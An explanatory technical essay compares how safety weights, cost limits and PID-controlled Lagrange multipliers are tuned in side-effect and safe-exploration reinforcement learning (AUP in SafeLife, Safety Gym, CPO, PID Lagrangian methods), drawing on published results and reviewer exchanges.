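SafeLife levels have millions of possible states, so an agent cannot learn the value of a goal that gives each state its own random reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* replaced the random goals with a single learned one. Training had three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and stores what it sees. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, learns to summarise each screen as a single number.
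2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and a second network spends a million steps learning its Q-function.
3. The agent learns the task with the AUP penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps.

Nobody chose the number for its meaning. It is whatever single quantity best helped the autoencoder reconstruct random play.

The researchers also dropped the scale term and divided by the number of auxiliary goals, n:

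R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

With one goal, this division has no effect, so the weight again depends on the units of the auxiliary reward, and the guarantee about λ = 1 no longer holds. A weight of 0.1 in SafeLife cannot be compared with 0.67 in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not take a starting value from the 2019 results.

The penalty weight also increased linearly during training, from 0.001 to its final value. If side effects are penalized heavily from the start, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing before it has learned the task. With a gradual increase, it first learns to earn reward and then learns to do so with fewer side effects. The cautious search does the opposite and starts with a high weight. Starting low suits a simulation, where damage during training is harmless. With this schedule, a designer has to choose a starting weight,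 a final weight and a rate of increase.

### Results on the four tasks

Three of the tasks involve creating patterns, which the game's code calls "append", and one involves removing them, called "prune". The researchers tuned on append-still-easy, which has no spawners and few green cells. Append-still has more green cells, and append-spawn adds spawners. Prune-still-easy has no spawners. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

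| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (used for tuning) | 27.8% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | higher |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, most of all on the one where the researchers had chosen the settings. On the other three, it reduced them by about a quarter to about three fifths. The agent lost reward as a result only on append-still. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have guided learning, because the agent learned faster once the penalty was in place.

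AUP did much better on append-spawn, the hardest of the four tasks, than on prune-still-easy, so task difficulty doesn't explain where it helps. The paper's first author lists this difference as an open question in a post about the paper, also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The units of reward don't easily explain the difference either. If the study kept SafeLife's usual points, the same λ weighed three times as heavily against each goal in prune-still-easy, which should have made the agent more careful there.

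Comparing AUP with the older penalty on changed cells helps explain part of the pattern. In prune-still-easy, where the board is static and counting changed cells comes close to counting damage, agents trained with the older penalty caused fewer side effects than those trained with AUP. In append-spawn, which has spawners, agents trained with the older penalty usually earned no reward. AUP compares acting with not acting at each step, so growth that happens either way largely cancels out. Its advantage was greatest where the number of changed cells was a poor measure of damage. The comparison slightly favours AUP, because the researchers tuned AUP on one of these tasks but took the strength of the older penalty from the 2019 SafeLife experiments.

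The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the version sent to reviewers, based on three trials per task, AUP caused less than 5% of the unpenalised agent's side effects on append-still-easy, the tuning task. On append-spawn, it caused 46% of the side effects and earned 131% of the reward, and on append-still the paper described the two agents' rewards as equal. The researchers later used four sets of random levels with three seeds each, and the reduction in side effects on the tuning task fell from more than 95% to about 72%. The post notes a lot of variance between the sets. AUP still reduced side effects, but the size of the reduction depended on which levels the game generated.

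### What changed from task to task

The safety weight, learning rates and network stayed the same on all four tasks, but the training procedure varied. On append-still, every agent trained for an extra million steps so that it could converge. On append-spawn, agents spent their first two million steps on append-still-easy and the next three million on append-spawn itself, and AUP's autoencoder and auxiliary Q-function trained on both. These changes applied to the unpenalised agent too, so they do not explain AUP's lead, but they do mean that someone decided how to train on each task. Training first on append-still-easy also makes append-spawn a weaker test of transfer, because append-still-easy was the task the researchers used for tuning.

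Training length also mattered. When the researchers extended three runs per task from 5 million to 15 million steps, AUP's side effects fell by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn. These figures come from the researchers' published reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. With only three seeds and large variation between levels, the smaller changes could be noise. The 53% fall is harder to dismiss as noise, and it came from training longer with all the safety settings unchanged.

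According to the reply, the researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, normally eight. The settings carried over to new tasks, but the researchers trained each agent from scratch and did not test it on new levels.

### The sweep over the weight

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* includes a sweep of the final weight on append-still-easy, with values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At the default of 0.1, the agent did the task with few side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

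The theory in the paper gives a rough idea of why. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, a move that the agent can undo in one step changes its average ability to pursue goals by less than 1. An irreversible change can alter it by up to 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33, at the study's discount factor. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.1 points for a reversible move and up to about 3.2 for an irreversible change, compared with the usual reward of three points for a finished cell. With λ = 5, the penalty for even a reversible move could be nearly 5 points. These are upper limits for a large set of goals, and the real penalties may have been far smaller. One reviewer also objected that the limit for reversible moves does not hold when the environment is random. But the limits show how a large λ can turn AUP into a penalty on movement.

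The default weight, 0.1, was the lowest value in the sweep. The researchers knew that AUP worked at 0.1 and that the agent caused much more damage with no penalty, but they did not look for the weight between 0 and 0.1 at which side effects return. They also tested nothing between 0.1 and 0.5, so the useful range might end just above the default or extend almost to 0.5. As the weight decreases through the four tested values, the agent goes from idle to cautious to useful, without becoming harmful. This is mild evidence against a sudden jump from idle to harmful behavior on this task, but the search stopped at the first good value.

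The version of the paper sent to reviewers gave the default as 0.01 in its main text and 0.1 in its appendix, which could have misled a designer who wanted to copy the setting.

The sweep also varied the number of dimensions in the autoencoder's summary and the number of training levels. More dimensions led to more side effects, apparently because the auxiliary Q-function became harder to learn. Training on more levels lowered the reward and increased side effects. The researchers attributed this to PPO's difficulty in generalising, but a reviewer was not convinced, because the unpenalised PPO agent did not get much worse. In every case, even the worst AUP configuration caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent. Both settings had less drastic effects than λ, which could stop the agent entirely.

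The researchers ran the sweep only on append-still-easy and tested the other three tasks at only one weight. A weight of 0.1 helped on all four tasks, but a different weight might have done much better on prune-still-easy or avoided the loss of reward on append-still. Calculating the sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues here would require three more sweeps. In later work, researchers try to avoid choosing a fixed AUP weight by having the algorithm adjust it during training.

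### What the reviewers asked

One reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* asked how the researchers had chosen the hyperparameters, since the sweep showed some sensitivity to them. The reviewer wrote that the results would be stronger if the researchers had set the defaults before the search, or had tuned them on one task and used the same values on the other three. In their reply, published by NeurIPS, the researchers said they had searched on append-still-easy and then applied the method to the other tasks "without further tuning". After the discussion, the reviewer called the reply strong and raised the paper's score from 7 to 8.

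The answer matters because results on four tasks would mean little if the researchers had tuned on all four. It does not give the size of the search or the settings covered. An earlier description of the project, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, mentions an autoencoder that summarised each screen with 16 numbers, whereas the paper's default is one, so the researchers evidently changed more than λ. The reply also reports that several auxiliary goals did no better than one, and that using the task's own reward as the auxiliary goal left reward and side effects about the same as without a penalty. So the choice of auxiliary goal matters, even though the goal needs no meaning, and a designer has to make that choice before λ can be useful.

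A second reviewer noticed that side effects sometimes rose as λ increased, and asked the researchers to check and explain this. The reviewer also pointed out that the sweep showed almost no side effects at the default, while the learning curve for the same setting showed some. The researchers explained that the sweep used only the last episode of training and the curve used a rolling average, but they did not explain the rise. With perfect training, giving the penalty a larger weight cannot increase the changes in ability that AUP penalizes. But the reviewers were looking at damage to green cells, which can rise even when those changes do not. Scores from the last episode of three runs are also noisy enough to produce such a pattern by chance.

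The tests support a limited claim of easy tuning. One weight, chosen on a simple task, reduced side effects on three related tasks in the same game, by amounts that ranged from modest to large. The tasks share their rules, their actions and the kind of object at risk, and no one tested the weight outside SafeLife. A note added in 2021 to *Attainable Utility Preservation* gives a reason for caution about less similar uses. When an agent physically handles nearby objects, damaging them affects what it can still achieve, but effects on the other side of the world may not. If they don't, no weight would make the agent avoid them.

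Another reviewer asked for a comparison of AUP with methods that limit cost directly, including Lagrangian methods, which OpenAI researchers had tested on simulated robots in 2019. In their reply, the authors promised results for another learning algorithm and for more auxiliary goals, but not this comparison. It would have been informative because designers set a different parameter when they use a cost limit than when they use AUP.

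## Safety Gym: replacing the safety weight with a cost limit

In the SafeLife and AUP experiments, researchers picked a safety weight and then trained an agent to find out how safe it was. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed setting a cost limit instead and letting the training algorithm set the weight. They wanted this constrained form of reinforcement learning to become the standard way to express safety requirements, and they built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to test it.

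### The argument for constraints

Their first objection to a fixed weight is that nobody can work out the right one in advance. A designer may know that a robot should touch hazards on at most 25 of every 1,000 steps, but no formula turns that requirement into a value of λ, so the only way to find out what a weight does is to train an agent with it. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

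The second objection is that even a weight that makes the finished agent safe does not limit the harm the agent does during training. Ray and colleagues expected this to matter more over time because they thought simulators would be too crude for tasks that involve people, so developers would have to train agents in the real world.

OpenAI's 2019 post announcing *Safety Gym* illustrates the argument with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

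Ray and colleagues add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which a system does not become meaningfully safer. A cost limit can mark that point, while a fixed weight keeps rewarding the agent for reducing cost further. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

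Their evidence that a weight is hard to choose includes an experiment from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost whenever it left a narrow safe strip. With a penalty weight of 1, it pursued reward and built up very large costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The only other weight tested was 50, so a useful value may lie between 1 and 5, but a designer would have had to search for it.

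### The benchmark

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to steer, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can attempt three tasks:

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | reaching a series of marked areas | entering hazard areas; at level 2, also touching fragile vases |
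| Button | pressing whichever button is highlighted | entering hazard areas, touching moving objects, pressing the wrong button |
| Push | pushing a box into a marked area | entering hazard areas; at level 2, also touching pillars |

Level 0 has no dangers and tests whether an agent can learn the task. Level 1 has some dangers and level 2 has many, and together these two levels contain 18 environments with costs. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with any unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost.

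Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which restricts how far one update can change the policy) received no information about cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a learned multiplier to these two. The fifth was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. The cost limit was 25 in every environment. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds each.

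The researchers tuned the hyperparameters by hand for each class of algorithm and do not report tuning them again for each environment. They warn that the results may not show each class's best performance. Their list of settings includes the cost limit but neither the learning rate nor the starting value of the multiplier, so readers must find these in the code that OpenAI released.

### Results with a limit of 25

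The table shows averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, relative to PPO without constraints. Excess cost is how much the cost per episode exceeds 25. The last column covers all unsafe steps during training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
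| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

In an environment where PPO has a cost of 75 per episode, these averages would mean a cost of about 55 for CPO and 26 for either multiplier method. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, so CPO's higher return does not count in its favour.

The multiplier methods' low average excess costs mean that they did not fail seriously in any environment, because an agent that stays under the limit scores zero, not a negative value that could offset an excess elsewhere. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.018 over 18 environments, so its excess in any single one was at most 0.32. This is strong evidence that one configuration can keep cost near a chosen limit across quite different robots and tasks. In the SafeLife experiments, by contrast, no single safety weight gave useful and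 safe behaviour in every task.

Return was much less consistent:

| Return relative to PPO | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Doggo learned to walk and do its tasks when training ignored cost, but it earned almost no reward when trained with a multiplier. Ray and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to fixed penalties that are too severe, but here the penalty was adjustable. They concluded that safe walking needed further research. Another learning rate, starting value or limit might have helped, but they published no sweep to test this.

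The experiment also included no agent with a fixed safety weight, so it shows that a learned multiplier can enforce a limit, but not how much tuning it saves compared with a weight. The paper relies on its conceptual argument and on earlier work, such as the 2017 experiment, for that comparison.

### Why a simple multiplier beat CPO

The poor result for CPO was a surprise, because in 2017 it had enforced limits better than a learned multiplier. Achiam and colleagues had designed it partly to avoid the multiplier's settings. A learned multiplier keeps its value from one update to the next and changes it according to the rule

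new λ = max(0, old λ + α · (C(π) − d))

where α is the multiplier learning rate. If α is too small, the penalty lags behind the agent's behaviour, and if it is too large, the algorithm overcorrects. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 and used 0.01, which worked better. They normally started λ at 0. In tests with the simplest robot, a start at 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

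Starting the multiplier high does not solve the problem in general either, since it may fall before the agent learns a dangerous behavior. The four-legged robot roughly kept to its cost limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to adjust.

CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update. It estimates how each small change to the policy would affect return and cost, then solves this problem:

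maximise the estimated gain in return, subject to current cost + estimated change in cost ≤ d, and distance from the old policy ≤ δ

CPO computes the multiplier on cost as part of solving for each policy update, so the designer does not need to know the scale of the rewards. Suppose the agent is exactly at its cost limit and can adjust its policy in two independent ways. Both raise return at the same rate, but the first also raises cost at that rate, while the second leaves cost unchanged. CPO arrives at a multiplier of 1, which cancels the benefit of the first adjustment, so it makes only the second. If all rewards were ten times larger, the multiplier would be 10 and the policy would change in the same way.

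The region within distance δ of the old policy is called the trust region, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a later method that builds on CPO, describes its radius as a hyperparameter. It matters because the estimates are reliable only near the old policy. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm solves each update exactly, the discounted cost of the new policy is at most

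d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which choosing one action with the new policy changes the expected future cost. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this comes to d + 5,629ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the guarantee would allow the cost to exceed the limit by 56, when the highest limit in their experiments was 10. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to ensure safety in practice, and CPO's performance depends on how good its estimates are.

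Ray and colleagues think that errors in these estimates caused the failure in Safety Gym, and that its environments are harder than those in the 2017 tests. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) similarly attributes CPO's tendency to overshoot the cost limit to noisy estimates of how actions affect cost, and to a constraint that has no influence until the policy is close to the limit. A learned multiplier λ probably copes better with such errors because it keeps rising while cost stays above the limit, whatever the reason. CPO starts afresh at each update, so it can repeat the same underestimate.

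In most of the 2017 tasks, CPO's cost also included a neural network's estimate of the probability that the agent was about to enter an unsafe state, which Ray and colleagues left out. This addition almost fully compensated for CPO's errors, though CPO nearly kept to the limit without it.

CPO also needed tuning in 2017. The prediction network had a time horizon and a weight, and Achiam and colleagues set the weight to 1 in most tasks and 0.01 in one. They also searched over three values of a setting that controls how far ahead the algorithm estimates an action's effect on cost. The highest value worked for the simplest robot but led the more complex ones to take unsafe steps. CPO needs no multiplier learning rate, as Achiam and colleagues said, but it has other settings that depend on the robot.

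### The limit as a hyperparameter

Safety Gym supplies the costs but leaves the designer to choose the limit, which Ray and colleagues call a hyperparameter. Published limits vary widely. The 2017 experiments used limits from 0.1 to 10, depending on the task. The same research group used 25 throughout Safety Gym. It later set limits of 25, 50 and 200 for different environments in the benchmark, as Achiam (2021) reports in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

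The effect of a limit also depends on what the designer counts. The 2019 experiments combined all dangers into one cost, so a step spent touching a vase counted as much as a step spent in a hazard area, and an agent could use its whole allowance on the worse of the two. A designer can set a separate limit for each danger, but must then choose several numbers. Because the limit applies to the average cost across episodes, an agent with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25.

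If the limit is too high, the agent may cause avoidable harm, because the multiplier falls whenever the cost is below the limit. If the limit is too low, the agent may stop doing the task. In a student project at Carleton College, a simulated car with a very low limit hardly moved, and longer training did little to help.

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compared their own method, D-ATACOM, with four methods that use a learned multiplier. D-ATACOM learns to predict future violations and converts the agent's actions into ones predicted to be safe. The tasks were moving a cart while balancing a pole on it, steering a robot around another robot, and playing air hockey with a robot arm.

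They tried three learning rates with ten seeds each for every method and task. They also varied the cost limit, which they call a budget, for D-ATACOM and two of the multiplier methods. For the other two multiplier methods, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, they used one budget per task and kept the multiplier learning rate at 0.035. The table shows some of the values they selected.

| Task | Learning rate, PPO-Lagrangian | Learning rate, LagSAC | Cost budget, D-ATACOM |
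|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 40 |
| Robot navigation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Air hockey | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The best learning rate for PPO-Lagrangian differed by a factor of ten between tasks. Some of these differences may matter little, since in navigation the learning rate had a significant effect on only one of the methods. The budgets are not directly comparable between tasks because cost in this study measures the size of a violation, in units that depend on the task, so a designer could not have reused one task's budget for the next.

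In the cart task, no method learned to be completely safe, so none could meet a very low budget. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, D-ATACOM balanced the pole where it started and never went to the target. Günster and colleagues conclude that too low a budget can reduce performance without making the agent safer. The effect was much weaker for WCSAC, one of the multiplier methods. An unattainable budget raises its multiplier, which gives safety more weight but does not forbid any action. Günster and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement is better when safety is critical, and a multiplier is better when partly meeting the budget is good enough.

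Günster and colleagues also state that D-ATACOM needs no excessive tuning, because it adjusts its most important safety threshold automatically. However, it adjusts that threshold to meet the cost budget, and the budget was the setting that stopped the agent from doing the task. To choose a workable budget, a designer has to know roughly how safe a useful agent can be, which Günster and colleagues learned by trying several budgets.

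### What a limit removes from tuning, and what it moves

Defenders of constraints can accept all this and still argue that a limit is better to choose because, unlike a weight, it has a plain meaning. People without technical training can discuss "at most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000", and anyone can check it by counting. A limit also fits how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers already work. Achiam points out that they use safety requirements, which are conditions a system must meet before they consider a risk controlled.

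This reply holds only if the cost measures the harm people care about. Some critics say constraints just move the problem of describing good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. Achiam acknowledges that Safety Gym's hazards are crude, and that researchers can use the benchmark to test a learning method but not to show whether a real system is safe to deploy.

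With a cost limit, the designer no longer has to search for the weight that produces a given level of safety. The algorithm does that search within a single training run, and in Safety Gym it largely succeeded in all 18 environments. The designer still has to decide which level is acceptable, and cannot know what return it will allow without training an agent. Someone who finds Doggo's near-zero return unacceptable would have to go back to sweeping over limits or other settings.

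The multiplier methods also make training only partly safe. Their cost rate over training was about a quarter of PPO's, but Achiam and colleagues note that a learned multiplier guarantees the limit only once training has converged. Before then, the multiplier's settings determine how long the agent trains with too weak a penalty. There is no agreed starting value. *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the later SafePO library, starts the multiplier at 0.001, while Spoor and colleagues start it at 1.0, both with a learning rate of 0.035.

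The right learning rate depends on the scale of the rewards, just as the right fixed weight does. Suppose an agent has a cost of 75 with a limit of 25, and becomes safe once λ reaches 5. Under the 2017 rule, with a learning rate of α = 0.01 and λ starting at 0, λ rises by 0.5 per update and reaches 5 in 10 updates. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ has to reach 50, which takes 100 updates, so the agent behaves unsafely for ten times as long. A fixed weight of 5 would leave it unsafe permanently. The designer has to raise the learning rate tenfold to restore the original speed, but a rate that is too high for the task makes the cost oscillate around the limit.

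## Controlling the multiplier with feedback: the PID Lagrangian method

OpenAI's researchers published no sweep of the multiplier's settings when they introduced Safety Gym in 2019. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel ran several in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). With the ordinary multiplier, they saw the cost oscillate or overshoot the limit in most of the benchmark's environments. They traced this to the rule that updates the multiplier and proposed adding terms to it. They also proposed rescaling the cost gradient so that the rule's settings no longer depend on the size of the rewards.

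### Why the ordinary update oscillates

With K_I in place of α for the multiplier learning rate, the ordinary update is:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K_I · (cost − limit))

The updates accumulate, so apart from the floor at zero, λ is K_I times the sum of all past gaps between cost and limit. Control engineers call this integral control, which is what the I in K_I stands for.

An invented example shows what the sum does. The cost limit is 25, K_I is 0.1, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and the first measured cost is 35. Each round of training changes the agent's cost by 10 · (1 − λ), so the cost rises by 10 without a penalty (λ = 0), holds steady at λ = 1, and falls by 10 at λ = 2.

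| Update | Measured cost | Cost − limit | New λ | Change in cost that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | +10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 2 | −10 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 7 | 35 | +10 | 1 | 0 |

At update 3 the cost is exactly at the limit, but λ is twice what the agent needs because the sum still contains two earlier violations. The cost therefore keeps falling, and λ decreases only while the cost is below the limit. Eventually λ drops to zero and the cost climbs again. Update 7 repeats update 1, so the cycle continues indefinitely.

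A lower learning rate makes the swings slower and larger. With K_I = 0.01, the cost in this example climbs to about 57 before λ passes 1.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes the same cycle in other kinds of machine learning. There, overshooting makes training enforce the limit more strictly than required, and performance suffers.

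Real training usually has some friction that the example lacks. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats training as a weight on a spring. Let x be the policy's parameters, g the gap between cost and limit, and ∇g the direction in which the parameters raise cost fastest. When λ follows the ordinary rule, the parameters obey

ẍ + Aẋ + K_I · g · ∇g = 0

where one dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy back towards the limit. The middle term is the friction, and A depends on how sharply return and cost curve as the parameters change. If A resists movement in every direction, the policy eventually settles at the limit, although it may swing back and forth on the way. In the example, return and cost change along straight lines, so A is zero and nothing damps the swings.

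Theory offers little help in avoiding them. Proofs that the ordinary method finds the best safe policy have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that this slow change can prolong the unsafe early phase of training.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of a controller that engineers use widely in industry. The PID version of the multiplier keeps the running sum and adds two terms:

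sum ← max(0, sum + cost − limit)

λ = max(0, K_P · (cost − limit) + K_I · sum + K_D · max(0, cost − previous cost))

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary rule.

The proportional term depends only on the current gap, so it appears as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and vanishes when the cost returns to the limit. With K_P = 0.1 in the example, the first measured cost of 35 now gives λ = 1 + 1 = 2, and the cost drops to 25. The proportional term is then zero, the sum still supplies λ = 1, and the cost stays at 25. In the spring equation, the new term adds friction in the direction that changes the cost.

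The cost settles this quickly only because of the numbers chosen for the example. With K_P = 0.2, the first λ is 3 and the cost falls to 15, rises to 25 and then 35, and repeats the cycle. It swings over the same range as it did without the proportional term, but twice as fast.

The proportional term is not enough on its own, because it is zero when the cost is at the limit, where the agent still needs a penalty. With K_P = 0.1 and no integral term, the example agent would stay at a cost of 35, where the proportional term gives λ = 1. The integral term removes this lasting excess.

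Sohrabi and colleagues rewrite the rule in a way that shows what the proportional term responds to. Without the derivative term and the floors at zero, it becomes

new λ = old λ + K_I · gap + K_P · (gap − previous gap)

When violations are getting worse, the multiplier rises faster than under the ordinary rule. When they are shrinking, it rises more slowly, and it can even fall while the cost is still above the limit. The PID Lagrangian paper contrasts this with momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, which strengthens the multiplier's increase when violations are shrinking and weakens it when they are growing.

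The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. Suppose the cost jumps from 10 to 18, with a limit of 25 and a running sum of zero. The ordinary rule leaves λ at 0. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.2, the PID rule sets λ to −0.7 + 1.6 = 0.9, so the penalty applies while the cost is still within the limit. The term ignores decreases in cost, so it never slows an agent that is becoming safer. Stooke and colleagues warn that predictive control of this kind may be prone to instability.

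### Sweeping the learning rate in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the new rule to PPO and tested it in four environments. They varied K_I over several powers of ten, tested each value with K_P set to 0, 0.25 and 1 in turn, and averaged four runs for each data point.

| Environment | Robot | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point | 25 |
| CarButton1 | Car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Doggo | 50 |
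| DoggoButton1 | Doggo | 200 |

To compare settings, they needed a measure of how unsafe a whole training run was. They used a figure of merit that adds up every excess over the limit:

cost figure of merit = sum, over all updates, of max(0, cost − limit)

A lower figure of merit is better. A plain average would hide the oscillations, since the costs in the table of seven updates average exactly 25 over each cycle. The figure of merit grows by 20 per cycle when the costs oscillate, while with K_P = 0.1 it grows by 10 at the first update and then stays constant. However, one long, severe violation can score the same as many slight ones, and because the researchers estimated the measure from noisy training data, even an agent exactly at the limit would accumulate some excess.

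In DoggoGoal2 with the ordinary rule, raising the multiplier learning rate K_I made the cost oscillations faster and smaller until they disappeared. The cost oscillated at low rates, contrary to the common worry that high rates cause oscillation, though high rates did reduce return.

The DoggoButton1 results suggest why. To keep the size of each policy update steady, Stooke and colleagues divide the training signal by 1 + λ in both the ordinary method and the new one. This gives the reward gradient a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, for example, the reward gradient gets only 10% of the weight. With K_I = 0.1, the weights jumped between their extremes from one update to the next, and the agent repeatedly stopped learning the task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weights stayed fairly steady, and the agent could learn from reward at every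 update.

In DoggoGoal2, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation for K_I above about 0.0001, and return stayed relatively high for K_I below about 0.1, a workable range of roughly a thousandfold. A plot of final return against the figure of merit showed that the proportional term produced combinations of high return and few violations that the ordinary rule had not reached at any learning rate tested.

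For both values of K_P, the figure of merit improved in all four environments when K_I was below about 0.1. At higher K_I, the integral term acted so fast that the proportional term made little difference.

Stooke and colleagues call their results a new state of the art for the benchmark. This comparison with earlier results is looser than their comparison with the ordinary rule, because only PointGoal1 kept the 2019 limit of 25. Doggo had earned almost no reward under that limit, and its 2020 limits were two and eight times as high.

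The derivative term was tested less thoroughly, since the sweeps behind the claim of robustness varied only K_I and K_P. In DoggoButton1, it removed the overshoot that remained under both the integral and the proportional-integral rules, and it slowed the cost's approach to the limit. In two other environments, the researchers raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit, which would give the operator of a real system more time to step in.

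### Balancing the reward and cost gradients

The multiplier learning rate, K_I, must scale in proportion to the rewards, as the right λ does. Under a PID rule, K_P, K_D and the starting value of λ must scale the same way. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this for K_I under the ordinary rule. Training looked the same with K_I = 0.1 and rewards multiplied by 10, with K_I = 0.01 and the original rewards, and with K_I = 0.001 and rewards divided by 10.

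Their remedy multiplies the cost gradient by a factor β, which the algorithm recalculates during training:

β = length of the reward gradient / length of the cost gradient

If the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient has length 2, β is 3, and the rescaled cost gradient also has length 6. If all rewards become ten times larger, the reward gradient has length 60 and β becomes 30, so the policy moves in the same direction as before for any given λ. Spoor and colleagues later used the same rescaling.

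Balancing also means that λ should approach 1. At the best policy that sits exactly at the limit, the reward gradient equals the right multiplier times the cost gradient, so the ratio of their lengths, β, already equals that multiplier. This gives designers an obvious starting value for λ, where earlier theory gave little guidance, although Stooke and colleagues started at 0.

The two pulls can cancel at any point on the return-cost frontier, the curve of the best return achievable at each level of cost, and β adjusts to make λ = 1 correct at each point. The balance therefore does not determine how much cost the agent should accept. Only feedback from the measured cost moves the agent to the point that meets the limit.

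To test the method, Stooke and colleagues trained agents in PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using K_I = 0.001, K_P = 0.1 and a limit of 25. Without balancing, the three learning curves differed greatly. The multiplier λ varied by factors of roughly ten, and with the largest rewards it had not reached its final value by the end of training. With balancing, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical. Tests with the ordinary rule in PointGoal1 and in the harder DoggoGoal2 gave similar results.

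They also tried computing β from how much each gradient would change the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters. This also worked, but the curves matched less closely.

### How much robustness the experiments show

The evidence for a wider range of workable learning rates is good by the standards of this literature. The sweep covered four environments and three robots of very different complexity, and the same two values of K_P helped in all of them. This is a better test of whether a setting transfers than AUP had in SafeLife, where the researchers swept the penalty weight on only one task.

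It is less clear how hard it is to find good gains. Stooke and colleagues chose theirs by hand and present this as a sign that the method is easy to use, but they do not report how many values they tried. K_P also varied between experiments, with values of 0.1, 0.25 or 1. The method has other settings besides the three gains. To cope with noisy cost estimates, they averaged the proportional term over recent updates with a smoothing coefficient of 0.95 and the derivative term with one of 0.9, measured the change in cost over a delay of 15 updates, and smoothed β with a coefficient of 0.9. They published no sweep of any of these additional settings.

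The reward-scale experiment is convincing evidence that the method handles a change of units, but not that it handles a change of task. Multiplying the rewards by ten does not change the hazards, the routes or the best policy, so a method that cancels the factor should produce the same curves. The right weight can also change when the units stay the same, as in the two-route example with the safe route blocked. Balancing could help there if the ratio of the gradients changed along with the right weight, but the experiment did not test that.

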